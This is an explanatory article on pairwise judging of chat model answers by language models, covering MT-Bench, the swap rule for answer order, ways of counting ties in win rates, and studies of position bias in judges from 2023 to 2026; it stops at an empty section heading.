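# Pairwise Judging by Language Models with a Tie Option: Answer Order, Reference Answers for Math, and Agreement with People

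## How a language model compares two answers

Pairwise judging is a method for evaluating AI systems. A language model, called the judge, reads a question and two answers from other models, then gives a verdict on which answer is better or whether they tie. Many verdicts together indicate which of those models answers better.

Researchers began using language models to compare answers because much of what people ask a chat assistant has no answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice test or check whether code works, but nobody can write a comparable program for a travel post about Hawaii, because many different posts would be acceptable. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE score an answer by how closely its wording matches a reference text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered such measures ineffective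 for open-ended questions and carried out the first systematic study of language models as judges.

Researchers usually treat human preference as the standard of quality for open-ended answers, but LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) describes it as "notoriously slow and expensive to collect". Zheng and colleagues paid their raters, mostly graduate students, $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. A language model judge costs far less. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports a price per evaluation of about $0.001 with a mid-tier model and $0.015 with a more expensive one, even though each evaluation took two calls to the judge. *RankJudge* (2026) reports a similar price of $0.0023 per match for Gemma 4 31B, a model with downloadable weights.

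A model's low price matters little if its verdicts are poor. Zheng and colleagues had reason to hope that a strong model would judge well, because developers train chat models on human feedback and the model might already have learned much of what people prefer. To test this, they needed questions, answers and human votes.

### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 questions in MT-Bench by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling information out of a text), reasoning, math, coding, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns. In one writing question, the user asks for a post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In a math question, the model first computes f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, then has to find an x for which f(x) = 0. Since f(2)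 = 0, a model that got the first turn right already has the only real solution. The second turn tests whether a model can use what came earlier in the conversation. Zheng and colleagues released the questions along with about 3,000 expert votes on answers from six models of the time.

Chatbot Arena, which the same group opened in 2023, is a public website where a visitor types any request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. The users were unpaid and had their own interests, so the data cover a much wider range of requests than MT-Bench, but were collected under much looser control.

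The website has since become a company, now called Arena, which still runs battles and takes public votes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard and that the company's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue. LMArena acknowledges in its *Arena-Rank* post that it has not maintained FastChat, the repository that holds the 2023 code, including the MT-Bench judging scripts, since the site became a company.

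MT-Bench remains in use, though often for purposes other than ranking the leading models. One is measuring the speed of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few words and a large model checks them in parallel to generate text faster. *AngelSpec* (2026) and *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) both run such systems on MT-Bench prompts as a sample of open-ended chat, and don't need the answers judged. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) uses a judge to check whether faster generation harms quality, and finds that the three most aggressive shortcuts lowered scores by a median of 2.3 points on a ten-point scale. In 2025, developers were also still testing newly trained models on the benchmark, as in *HelpSteer3* (2025) and *RLBFF* (2025).

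The human votes have since been reused to test judges. Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge on 400 pairs drawn from a set of 3,355 with human labels.

### The default prompt

The prompt, the text that the judge receives as input, defines its task. Zheng and colleagues' prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge of the responses of two AI assistants. It should choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, considering factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The prompt does not assign weights to these factors, so the judge has to decide, for example, whether a short, correct answer is better than a more imaginative one with a small mistake. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their study combines all these qualities into one measure.

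The judge must then compare the two responses and write a short explanation before it gives its verdict. A language model produces text from left to right, so the explanation becomes part of the input it uses to produce the verdict. An explanation written after the verdict could not affect it.

The explanation also lets people check the judge's reasons against the answers. In one published example, a user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, repeats the same phrase about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, which LMSYS had trained on conversations, discusses interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, prefers Vicuna's answer, describing it as relevant and accurate and LLaMA's as repetitive and short on clear examples.

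The prompt then tells the judge not to let the order or length of the responses influence its decision, and not to favor certain names of the assistants (here only "Assistant A" and "Assistant B"). A model can still fail to follow these instructions. GPT-4, the most consistent of three judges in 2023, changed its verdict on about a third of a set of deliberately similar pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. However, Soumik found that five newer judges showed almost no preference for either position when comparing identical answers.

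The judge must end its reply with one of three codes: A if assistant A is better, B if assistant B is better, or C for a tie. A script finds the codes and counts the results, so nobody has to read the explanations. A reply without a readable code counts as an error. GPT-4 made no such errors in the 2023 tests. Vicuna-13B, a far weaker model, made them in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the wording of the prompt, often because it wrote something like "Answer A is better than answer B" instead of the code.

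The prompt does not define a tie, so the judge has to determine how close two answers must be before it chooses C. The human raters read almost the same instructions, but theirs also included a request to use the tie button sparingly.

After the instructions, the prompt gives the user's question, assistant A's answer and assistant B's answer, each between labels that mark its start and end. For math questions, Zheng and colleagues also tried a version with a reference answer, a solution that serves as the standard for correctness.

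Current prompts keep much of this structure and vary the rest. *BayesJudge* (2026) uses a prompt for comparing two summaries of a text that opens with nearly the same sentence and offers the same three letters, but it doesn't warn about bias, and the judge may output only a single letter. Soumik asked for a structured record with one field for the verdict (A, B or tie) and another for the reasoning, which a program can read more reliably than a verdict code embedded in running text.

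### Questions with two turns

The second turn of an MT-Bench question makes the judge's prompt harder to lay out. The judge has to read two questions and four answers, and each model's second answer often makes sense only in light of its first.

Zheng and colleagues first tried a separate prompt for each turn. In one example of how this failed, the user asked for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, and then for a concrete plan, with a budget, for "your second example". Assistant A had listed Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory* second and wrote a plan for it. Assistant B wrote a plan about the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4 lost track of which assistant had said what, took the *Mona Lisa* to be the second example for both, and gave the win to B because it concluded that A had missed the point.

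The remedy was to put both full conversations into one prompt. The judge reads both turns of the user's conversation with assistant A, then both turns with assistant B, and focuses on the second question. Zheng and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the mix-ups. It also separates the two answers being compared, because assistant B's first turn comes between them.

### The swap rule

A single verdict cannot show whether the judge preferred an answer itself or its position. Zheng and colleagues therefore call the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Under this swap rule, an answer wins only if the judge picks it both times, and every other result counts as a tie.

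Comparing the verdicts from the two orders requires translating positions back into answers. Suppose answer X comes first in one call and answer Y comes first in the other. A judge that consistently prefers X will choose the first answer in one call and the second in the other, so its two codes will differ even though both favor X. If it outputs the code for the first answer both times, its verdicts contradict each other, because it has chosen X once and Y once. *BayesJudge* likewise translates the codes from the swapped order, changing A to B and B to A and keeping C as a tie.

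Each call has three possible verdicts, so two calls have nine possible combinations. The last column of the table shows invented counts for 80 questions, for the example that follows the table.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | What the judge did | Recorded outcome | Invented count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First better | Second better | Chose X both times | X wins | 34 |
| Second better | First better | Chose Y both times | Y wins | 18 |
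| Tie | Tie | Declared a tie both times | Tie | 6 |
| First better | First better | Chose X, then Y | Tie | 12 |
| Second better | Second better | Chose Y, then X | Tie | 2 |
| First better | Tie | Chose X, then declared a tie | Tie | 3 |
| Tie | Second better | Declared a tie, then chose X | Tie | 1 |
| Second better | Tie | Chose Y, then declared a tie | Tie | 1 |
| Tie | First better | Declared a tie, then chose Y | Tie | 3 |

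Only two combinations produce a win. The other seven count as ties, but not all of them mean that the answers are equally good. When the judge declares a tie in both orders, it has found neither answer better either time. In a reversal, it names a different winner when the order changes, so the position of the answers outweighed whatever difference the judge saw between them. When it names a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other, it shows some sign of a preference, but one too weak to hold in both orders.

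A summary that lists only wins, losses and ties doesn't show why each tie occurred. A judge that always picked the first answer without reading either would record 80 ties on 80 questions, as would a judge that read both answers and found every pair equal. A judge that chose at random among the three verdicts would record ties on seven pairs in nine, or 78%. The rule seldom produces a win by accident, but it produces many ties with different causes.

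Researchers still judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers. Soumik kept a verdict if both calls agreed and otherwise recorded a tie. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) likewise records a tie when the two calls pick different winners, but if one call fails, it keeps the other's verdict. This saves the comparison, but the verdict for that pair is no longer checked for the effect of answer order.

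Other designs keep more of the information from the two orders. In *Before the Action* (2026), the judge chooses among five levels, from "significantly better" for one side through a tie to "significantly better" for the other, worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 points. The method then averages the scores from the two orders. A modest win in one order and a tie in the other average to 0.625 for the favored side, whereas the swap rule would record a tie. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for running judges, can keep the two verdicts as separate records for later analysis. It also has a mode that saves computation by judging each pair only once.

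### From verdicts to a win rate

The table gives invented counts for a judge that compared answers from two models, X and Y, to 80 single-turn questions. Judging each pair in both orders takes 160 calls. Under the swap rule, model X has 34 wins and model Y has 18. The remaining 28 pairs are ties: 6 that the judge declared in both orders, 14 reversals, and 8 with a win in one order and a tie in the other.

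There are two common ways to turn these numbers into a win rate. The first treats a tie as half a win for each side:

win rate with ties as half wins = (wins + ½ × ties) / all pairs

For model X this gives (34 + 14) / 80 = 60.0%. The second drops the ties:

win rate without ties = wins / (wins + losses)

Now the result is 34 / 52 = 65.4%. Not a single verdict has changed, and model X has gained more than five points.

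The second formula, which leaves out ties, always gives a figure at least as far from 50% as the first, because it divides the same lead by a smaller number of pairs. The gap widens as ties become more common. Suppose another judge, more hesitant or more sensitive to order, gave 17 wins for X, 9 for Y and 54 ties. Without ties, the win rate would still be 65.4%, but with ties as half wins it would fall to 55.0%. Readers need the number of ties in either case, because dropping ties hides how often the judge failed to find a stable winner, and counting them as half wins can make two models look more alike than they are when the judge is inconsistent.

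Some current sources count a tie as half a win, and others exclude ties. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) awards one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* credits 0.5 to each side for a tie before it computes a ranking. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings* leaderboard excludes ties from its head-to-head win rates. Comparing percentages from sources that treat ties differently means little until they are converted to the same formula.

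Judging every pair twice doubles the bill. Zheng and colleagues mention a cheaper alternative: judge each pair once and decide at random which answer goes first. The example shows how this works. With X first on every question, the judge chose X 49 times and Y 21 times and declared 10 ties, a win rate of 67.5% with ties as half wins. With Y first on every question the figures were 37, 33 and 10, or 52.5%. Random ordering mixes the two, so its result should on average lie halfway between them, at 60.0%. (That it equals the result under the swap rule is partly luck, since the 8 pairs with a win in one order and a tie in the other happen to split evenly between X and Y.)

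This works for averages over many questions. On any one question, the verdict may still depend entirely on the order of the answers, and a single call isn't enough to tell. A developer who wants a rough ranking from thousands of questions may accept that. With 80 questions, or when individual verdicts matter, the second call is usually worth its cost, which is now a cent or less for many judges.

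### Scoring each answer alone

The main alternative to pairwise judging is single-answer scoring. The judge sees the question and one answer, writes a short explanation, and gives a rating from 1 to 10. With only one answer, there is no order to swap. The "MT-Bench score" is the average of these ratings over the benchmark's 160 turns.

Scoring answers one at a time takes far fewer calls than comparing them in pairs. N models form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so six models make 15 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Comparing six models on both turns of MT-Bench in both orders takes 4,800 calls, while scoring every answer once takes 960. For fifty models, comparing takes 392,000 calls and scoring takes 8,000. *WB ELO*, a note on the scoring of the WildBench benchmark, puts the cost of comparing at about $15 per pair, or some $18,000 for fifty models, and the cost of scoring at $5 per model, or $250 in all. It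 therefore derives the comparisons from the scores. The model with the higher score on a question wins if the difference is at least three points, and anything closer is a tie. Comparing every model with a single fixed opponent also keeps the number of pairs in line with the number of models, but most models are then never compared directly with each other.

Zheng and colleagues warned that a judge scoring one answer at a time may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores may shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. Neither problem had much effect in 2023. GPT-4's scores agreed well with its pairwise verdicts, and the tested models' scores were far apart, ranging from 2.61 for LLaMA-13B to 8.99 for GPT-4.

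Newer evidence supports both warnings. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about 20 different values when it scored answers, and 66.5% of pairs ended with equal scores. The experimenters then had GPT-5 compare the answers in 7,000 pairs directly, with a tie allowed, and it declared a tie on only 3.9% of them. In 3,662 of those pairs, the separate scores had tied although one answer was better by the study's standard. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these, and accuracy on them was 78.5%. So most of the ties came from the coarse scale rather than an inability to tell the answers apart, though the judge was still wrong on about a fifth of these close cases.

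The choice of judge affected both scores and rankings in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), where five models answered the MT-Bench questions and each scored all the answers, including its own. Under four of the five judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored within 0.3 points of one another. The differences between judges were much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.91 with GPT-5.2 as judge and 9.62 with Gemini 3 Flash. Three different models ranked first, depending on the judge.

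## Experiments that swap the order of the answers

Researchers measure how much a judge depends on answer order by comparing its two verdicts on each pair before the swap rule merges them. One judge changed its verdict on nearly nine pairs in ten and another on one in fifty. Some judges are consistent on one set of questions and much less so on another.

### The 2023 test

Answer order can affect a judge's verdict most when neither answer is clearly better. Zheng and colleagues therefore built pairs of near-equal answers by calling GPT-3.5 twice on each of the 80 first-turn questions in MT-Bench. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to 0.7. At that setting, two calls usually produce differently worded answers of similar quality, whereas at 0 they tend to produce the same answer. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders, using the default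 prompt.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer | Unreadable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Claude-v1 kept its verdict on only 19 of the 80 pairs, and whenever it changed its verdict, it favored whichever answer came first. GPT-4 was the most consistent, keeping its verdict on 52 pairs, but it also favored the first answer in 24 of the other 28. With a sample of 80, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the ranking of the three judges is fairly secure.

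Claude-v1's preference depended partly on the assistants' names. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1 favored the first answer on only 11.2% of pairs and the second on 28.7%. They took this as a sign that it favored the label "Assistant A" in either position. GPT-4's results hardly changed.

Two samples from the same model often make the same points, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that even people cannot always tell which is better. Ideally a judge would declare a tie in both orders. The 2023 judges did so every time when the two answers were identical, but no longer did so consistently when the answers differed slightly in wording or examples. Soumik found that newer judges show almost no preference between identical answers, but for the same reason, we cannot infer from this how they treat answers that are merely similar.

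In one published example, GPT-4 used small differences to justify opposite verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. A user asked about business etiquette in Japan, and GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B each replied with a list of customs. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed and pointed out that it covered dress and language, which Vicuna's did not. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 called that one more detailed because it mentioned titles and eye contact. Both observations are accurate, so someone who read only one explanation would find a sensible reason for the verdict and no sign that order had played a part.

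#### Easier pairs

GPT-4 also judged pairs of answers from different models, with GPT-3.5 on one side each time.

| Pair | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 | 67.5% | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B | 73.8% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

LLaMA-13B, the base model that tended to repeat itself, was so much weaker than its opponent that the order changed only one verdict in 80. GPT-4 was consistent on 54 pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, two models of similar strength, and on 52 pairs in which GPT-3.5 wrote both answers. Order therefore affected GPT-4 about as much when two different models were closely matched as when both answers came from the same model. Developers most need a judge for such close comparisons.

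Zheng and colleagues also broke the results down by type of question, without specifying which judge or which answers the breakdown covers.

| Category | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Coding | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Extraction | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Roleplay | 68% | 30% | 2% |
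| Science and engineering | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Writing | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 36% | 60% | 4% |

Every figure is an even percentage, which suggests 50 comparisons per category. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the gap between 86% and 36% is large. Order mattered most for questions with many acceptable answers and least for questions whose answers are right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues warn that the judges were more confident in the math and coding categories, even though their judgments there could often be wrong.

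### Measuring frequency and direction

Later experiments use several measures, which can give different impressions of the same judge. In the invented example that illustrated the swap rule, the judge compared 80 pairs in both orders and gave the same result both times on 58. Its order consistency is therefore 58/80, or 72.5%, and its flip rate is 27.5%. Neither figure shows which position benefited. If a change between a win and a tie counts in favor of the position that won, 18 of the 22 inconsistent pairs favored whichever answer came first, and 4 favored whichever came second.

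Net lean shows which position the judge favors. It is the share of wins that went to the answer shown first, minus one half. Over both orders, the judge named a winner 140 times and chose the answer shown first 82 times (58.6%), so the net lean is 0.086.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a separate work from Soumik's paper of the same main title, use three measures. Position consistency is their name for order consistency. Preference fairness gives the direction on a scale from −1, for a judge that always chooses the first answer, to 1, for one that always chooses the second. They define it with a weighted formula, in which r is the number of inconsistent pairs that favor the second answer and p the number that favor the first:

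raw score = r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p)

They then rescale the result to the range from −1 to 1. The weights turn out to make no difference, because (r² − p²)/(r + p) equals r − p. For pairwise judging, the measure therefore comes down to this:

preference fairness = (r − p) / all pairs

The invented judge scores (4 − 18)/80, or −0.175.

If a judge never declares a tie, its net lean is exactly half the size of its preference fairness. A consistent pair gives one win to each position, while a pair that flips gives both wins to the same position. Net lean is therefore at most half the flip rate, and it reaches that limit only when every flip favors the same position, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would flip on about half of all pairs and have a net lean near zero.

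The third measure, repetition stability, is also needed because a judge may pick at random. Some verdicts change simply because a model's output varies from one call to the next, and a swap test alone would count those changes as effects of the order. Shi and colleagues repeat the same prompt several times, take the share of repeats that gave the most common verdict, and average this share over all prompts. A score of 1 means that the judge always gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated. With three repeats, a prompt that yields two votes for A and one for B contributes 0.67.

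All of these direction measures need both orders, and *BayesJudge* includes a short proof that one isn't enough. Suppose that a judge's preference for answer X, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of picking X divided by the chance of picking Y), is 2.0 when X comes first and 0.4 when X comes second. The average, 1.2, is the preference for X itself, and half the difference, 0.8, is the effect of coming first. The 2.0 alone could come from a strong preference for X and no position bias, from no preference and a strong bias, or from any mixture that adds up to 2.0. The calculation assumes that coming first helps X as much as it helps Y. Since judges usually output a letter rather than a probability, a reliable estimate also takes many pairs.

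### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues applied these measures to 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, added seven more models in an appendix, and collected over 150,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with answers from Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks, the judges compared design documents, such as diagrams of a program's structure, from ten models with a human's version. They assessed one quality of a design at a time, such as its faithfulness to the requirements. Each judge made 4,800 judgments on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench to cover every pair in both orders.

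Random variation explained little of the effect of answer order. In a smaller test with three repeats per prompt and a temperature of 1, most judges scored above 0.85 for repetition stability, and GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.95 or more on both benchmarks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 had a stability of 0.97 but an order consistency of only 0.82, so it changed its verdict far more often after a swap than after a plain repeat. Among the weaker judges, though, Llama 3.1 8B had a stability of 0.75 on MT-Bench and failed to give a usable verdict a quarter of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed on 96% of DevBench prompts, which makes its scores there meaningless.

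The table gives results for eight of the 22 models. A positive figure for direction means that the judge favored the second answer.

| Judge | MT-Bench: order consistency | MT-Bench: direction | DevBench: order consistency | DevBench: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
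| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | −0.21 | 0.54 | −0.45 |

The strong lean toward the first answer seen in 2023 was no longer typical. On MT-Bench, 11 of the 15 main judges leaned toward the second answer, though several only slightly. A judge's results on one benchmark did not predict its results on the other. Llama 4 Scout was among the more consistent judges on MT-Bench, but on DevBench it kept only 12% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, and nearly all the others favored whichever answer came second. Claude 3 Haiku did nearly the same. GPT-4 had almost no lean on MT-Bench and a moderate lean toward the first answer on DevBench. For GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a correction based on the lean on one benchmark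 would have been wrong on the other.

These figures cannot isolate the effect of a tie option. One benchmark allowed ties and the other did not, but they also differ in their questions, the models compared, the instructions and the opponent, and any of these could account for a change in consistency. Shi and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of which benchmark allowed ties. They name DevBench in their description of the experiment and MT-Bench in their appendix. The appendix seems more likely to be right, since they kept the benchmarks' original prompts and the MT-Bench prompt includes a tie.

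They ran a smaller test with three answers at a time, in which a judge counted as consistent only if it picked the same winner in three different arrangements. With three answers instead of two, GPT-4o's consistency on MT-Bench fell from 0.76 to 0.68, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some decline was likely because the standard is stricter, but the weaker judge's consistency fell far more.

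#### Quality gap and length

Shi and colleagues conclude that the difference in quality between two answers strongly affects order consistency. They measure this difference by how far a model's win rate against its opponent is from one half, counting each tie or inconsistent pair as half a win. For every judge they tested, plotting consistency against win rate gives a U shape, with high consistency for models that nearly always win or nearly always lose and low consistency in between.

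Some of this U shape follows from the arithmetic. The win rates and consistency scores come from the same verdicts, and every inconsistent pair pulls a win rate toward 50%. A model can reach a win rate of 90% only if the judge is consistent on at least 80% of its pairs, while a win rate of 50% is possible at any level of consistency. The plot would have an empty region below the curve even if quality had no influence on a judge's sensitivity to order. The 2023 comparison provides better evidence because it used models of known strength. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs with the very weak LLaMA-13B and on 67.5% with the closely matched Claude-v1. The conclusion is probably right, but the size of the effect in the newer study is hard to estimate.

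Answer length did very little to predict whether a judge stayed consistent when the answers were swapped. Shi and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts consistency, then checked how much worse it became without each variable. They used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra variables, with lower scores being better. On MT-Bench, the score rose by 753 points without the quality gap between the answers, by 718 without the judge's identity, and by 1 without answer length. Length did a little more to predict which position a judge favored. On the two benchmarks together, removing it raised the score by 15 points, compared with 1,462 for the judge's identity. These results concern only order effects, and a judge could strongly prefer longer answers and still be perfectly consistent, because the longer answer stays longer after a swap.

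The judges also agreed much more on some pairs than on others. At least 12 of the 15 judges gave the same verdict on over half of the MT-Bench comparisons. Eight or more disagreed with the most common verdict on fewer than 2%. Shi and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as those where the judges disagree with one another, the models have similar win rates, and most judges are sensitive to order. Even so, two judges with similar overall consistency often gave different verdicts on individual pairs, so an average score does not show which of a judge's verdicts to distrust.

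### Judges from 2024 to 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest test of newer models in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges that nine providers released between April 2024 and March 2026. Their MT-Bench data consist of 2,391 comparisons with expert votes. They also used JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in math, coding, writing and analysis, labeled for objective correctness.

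Norman and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and, wherever they could, switched off or sharply limited the reasoning that many recent models do before they answer. This kept the conditions comparable, but the results describe these models only in a restricted form. The researchers had predicted that three judges with reasoning ability, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would each have a net lean below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Because the models could do little or no reasoning during the test, the failed prediction doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped.

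On MT-Bench, net lean ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge's model family did not reliably predict its lean, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-largest at 0.125. A consistency test had 17 of the 21 judges compare each pair in both orders three to five times. The table shows 12 of these 17, ordered from fewest to most flips on MT-Bench. Repeatability is agreement across repeated runs on MT-Bench, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

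| Judge | Net lean, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.958 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.085 | 0.946 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 | 0.954 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.188 | 0.916 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.932 |
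| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.988 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.123 | 0.164 | 0.935 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.196 | 0.889 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.992 |

The mean flip rate of the 17 judges was about 10% on MT-Bench. In 2023, even GPT-4 changed its verdict on 35% of pairs, but that test was harder because both answers in each pair came from the same model and were meant to be close. The 17 judges were tested on the comparisons with expert votes, many of which are lopsided because they involve six models, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. A fairer comparison is with GPT-4's 20% average on the three pairs of different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed their verdicts on only around 4% of comparisons, so the best judges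 have probably become much less sensitive to order. It isn't clear that MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B, at 18% and 19%, are less sensitive than GPT-4 was.

Net lean can miss verdict changes that offset each other. GPT-5.4-mini's lean of 0.013 was among the smallest in the study, yet it changed its verdict on 13.7% of pairs when the answers were swapped. If it declared no ties, about 8% of pairs flipped toward one position and 6% toward the other. Such flips nearly cancel out in an average win rate, but they matter when a developer uses individual verdicts, for instance to choose which answer to show a user.

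Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992, but also the largest net lean and the highest flip rate on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox. A judge that always picked the first answer would give identical results in every run, so rerunning the same prompts cannot expose a fixed preference for a position.

Repeated runs of Qwen 3 8B differed from its majority verdict only about 0.5% of the time, so nearly all of its flips must be due to answer order. For GPT-5.4-mini and MiniMax M2.7, the figure was close to 6%, even at a temperature of 0. Some of their flips are probably ordinary variation between runs, which would also explain why they go in both directions and leave such a small net preference for either position.

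However, some of the lean figures look too high. Without ties, net lean cannot exceed half the flip rate, but it does for 9 of the 17 judges, and for four of them (Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) it exceeds the whole flip rate. Norman and colleagues don't explain this, but the most likely cause is the tie option. They define the lean as the distance between one half and the probability that "A" wins, but don't say how they count ties. If ties stay in the total, an unbiased judge that declares a tie 10% of the time will give each position 45% of the verdicts and appear to have a lean of 0.05. Including ties can also make a lean look smaller. The invented judge from earlier had a lean of 0.086 among the 140 verdicts that named a winner, but only 0.013 among all 160. The flip rates don't have this problem, so they are the safer guide, and they support the same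 conclusion about Qwen 3 8B.

### Why the effect depends on the task

The mean flip rate rose from about 0.10 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, and 13 of the 17 judges became less consistent. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 0.077 to 0.253. JudgeBench contains many math and coding questions and its labels are based on correctness, so this increase seems at first to contradict the 2023 results, in which verdicts on such questions were the most stable.

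The two findings are consistent if how often a judge changes its verdict depends on how clear the difference between the answers looks to that judge. In a simple math question, two answers may end in different numbers, and the judge settles on one of them, rightly or wrongly. JudgeBench problems are harder, and a judge that cannot work out which solution is correct is left with two plausible texts, much as it is with two decent essays on economic policy. The exceptions support this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, changed their verdicts even less often there than on MT-Bench. The other two exceptions, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7, changed theirs only slightly less often. How hard it is to tell a benchmark's answers apart therefore depends on the judge.

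Summaries of the same article are another source of close pairs. *BayesJudge* drew 1,000 pairs from SummEval, a collection of summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair in both orders, answering with a single letter each time, and the order had a systematic effect on its verdicts. Accounting for this effect in the paper's statistical model raised the average probability that the statistical model assigned to held-out verdicts of people and the judge by about 14%. The same change raised it by about 70% in simulated data with a strongly biased judge, so the effect on real summaries was noticeable but moderate.

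The closeness of the answers alone cannot explain the most extreme results. Llama 4 Scout consistently chose the second answer on DevBench, whereas guessing between designs it couldn't tell apart would have produced choices in both directions. On the same designs, Qwen2.5 7B strongly favored the first answer, and Llama 3.3 70B was more consistent than it had been on MT-Bench. A plausible explanation is that a judge with no clear reason to choose between close answers falls back on a default that depends on the model and the form of the prompt. The experiments so far don't test this directly, because the benchmarks differ in too many ways. A judge's order consistency on a public benchmark is no substitute for a swap test on the answers it will have to compare.

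### Order consistency and correctness

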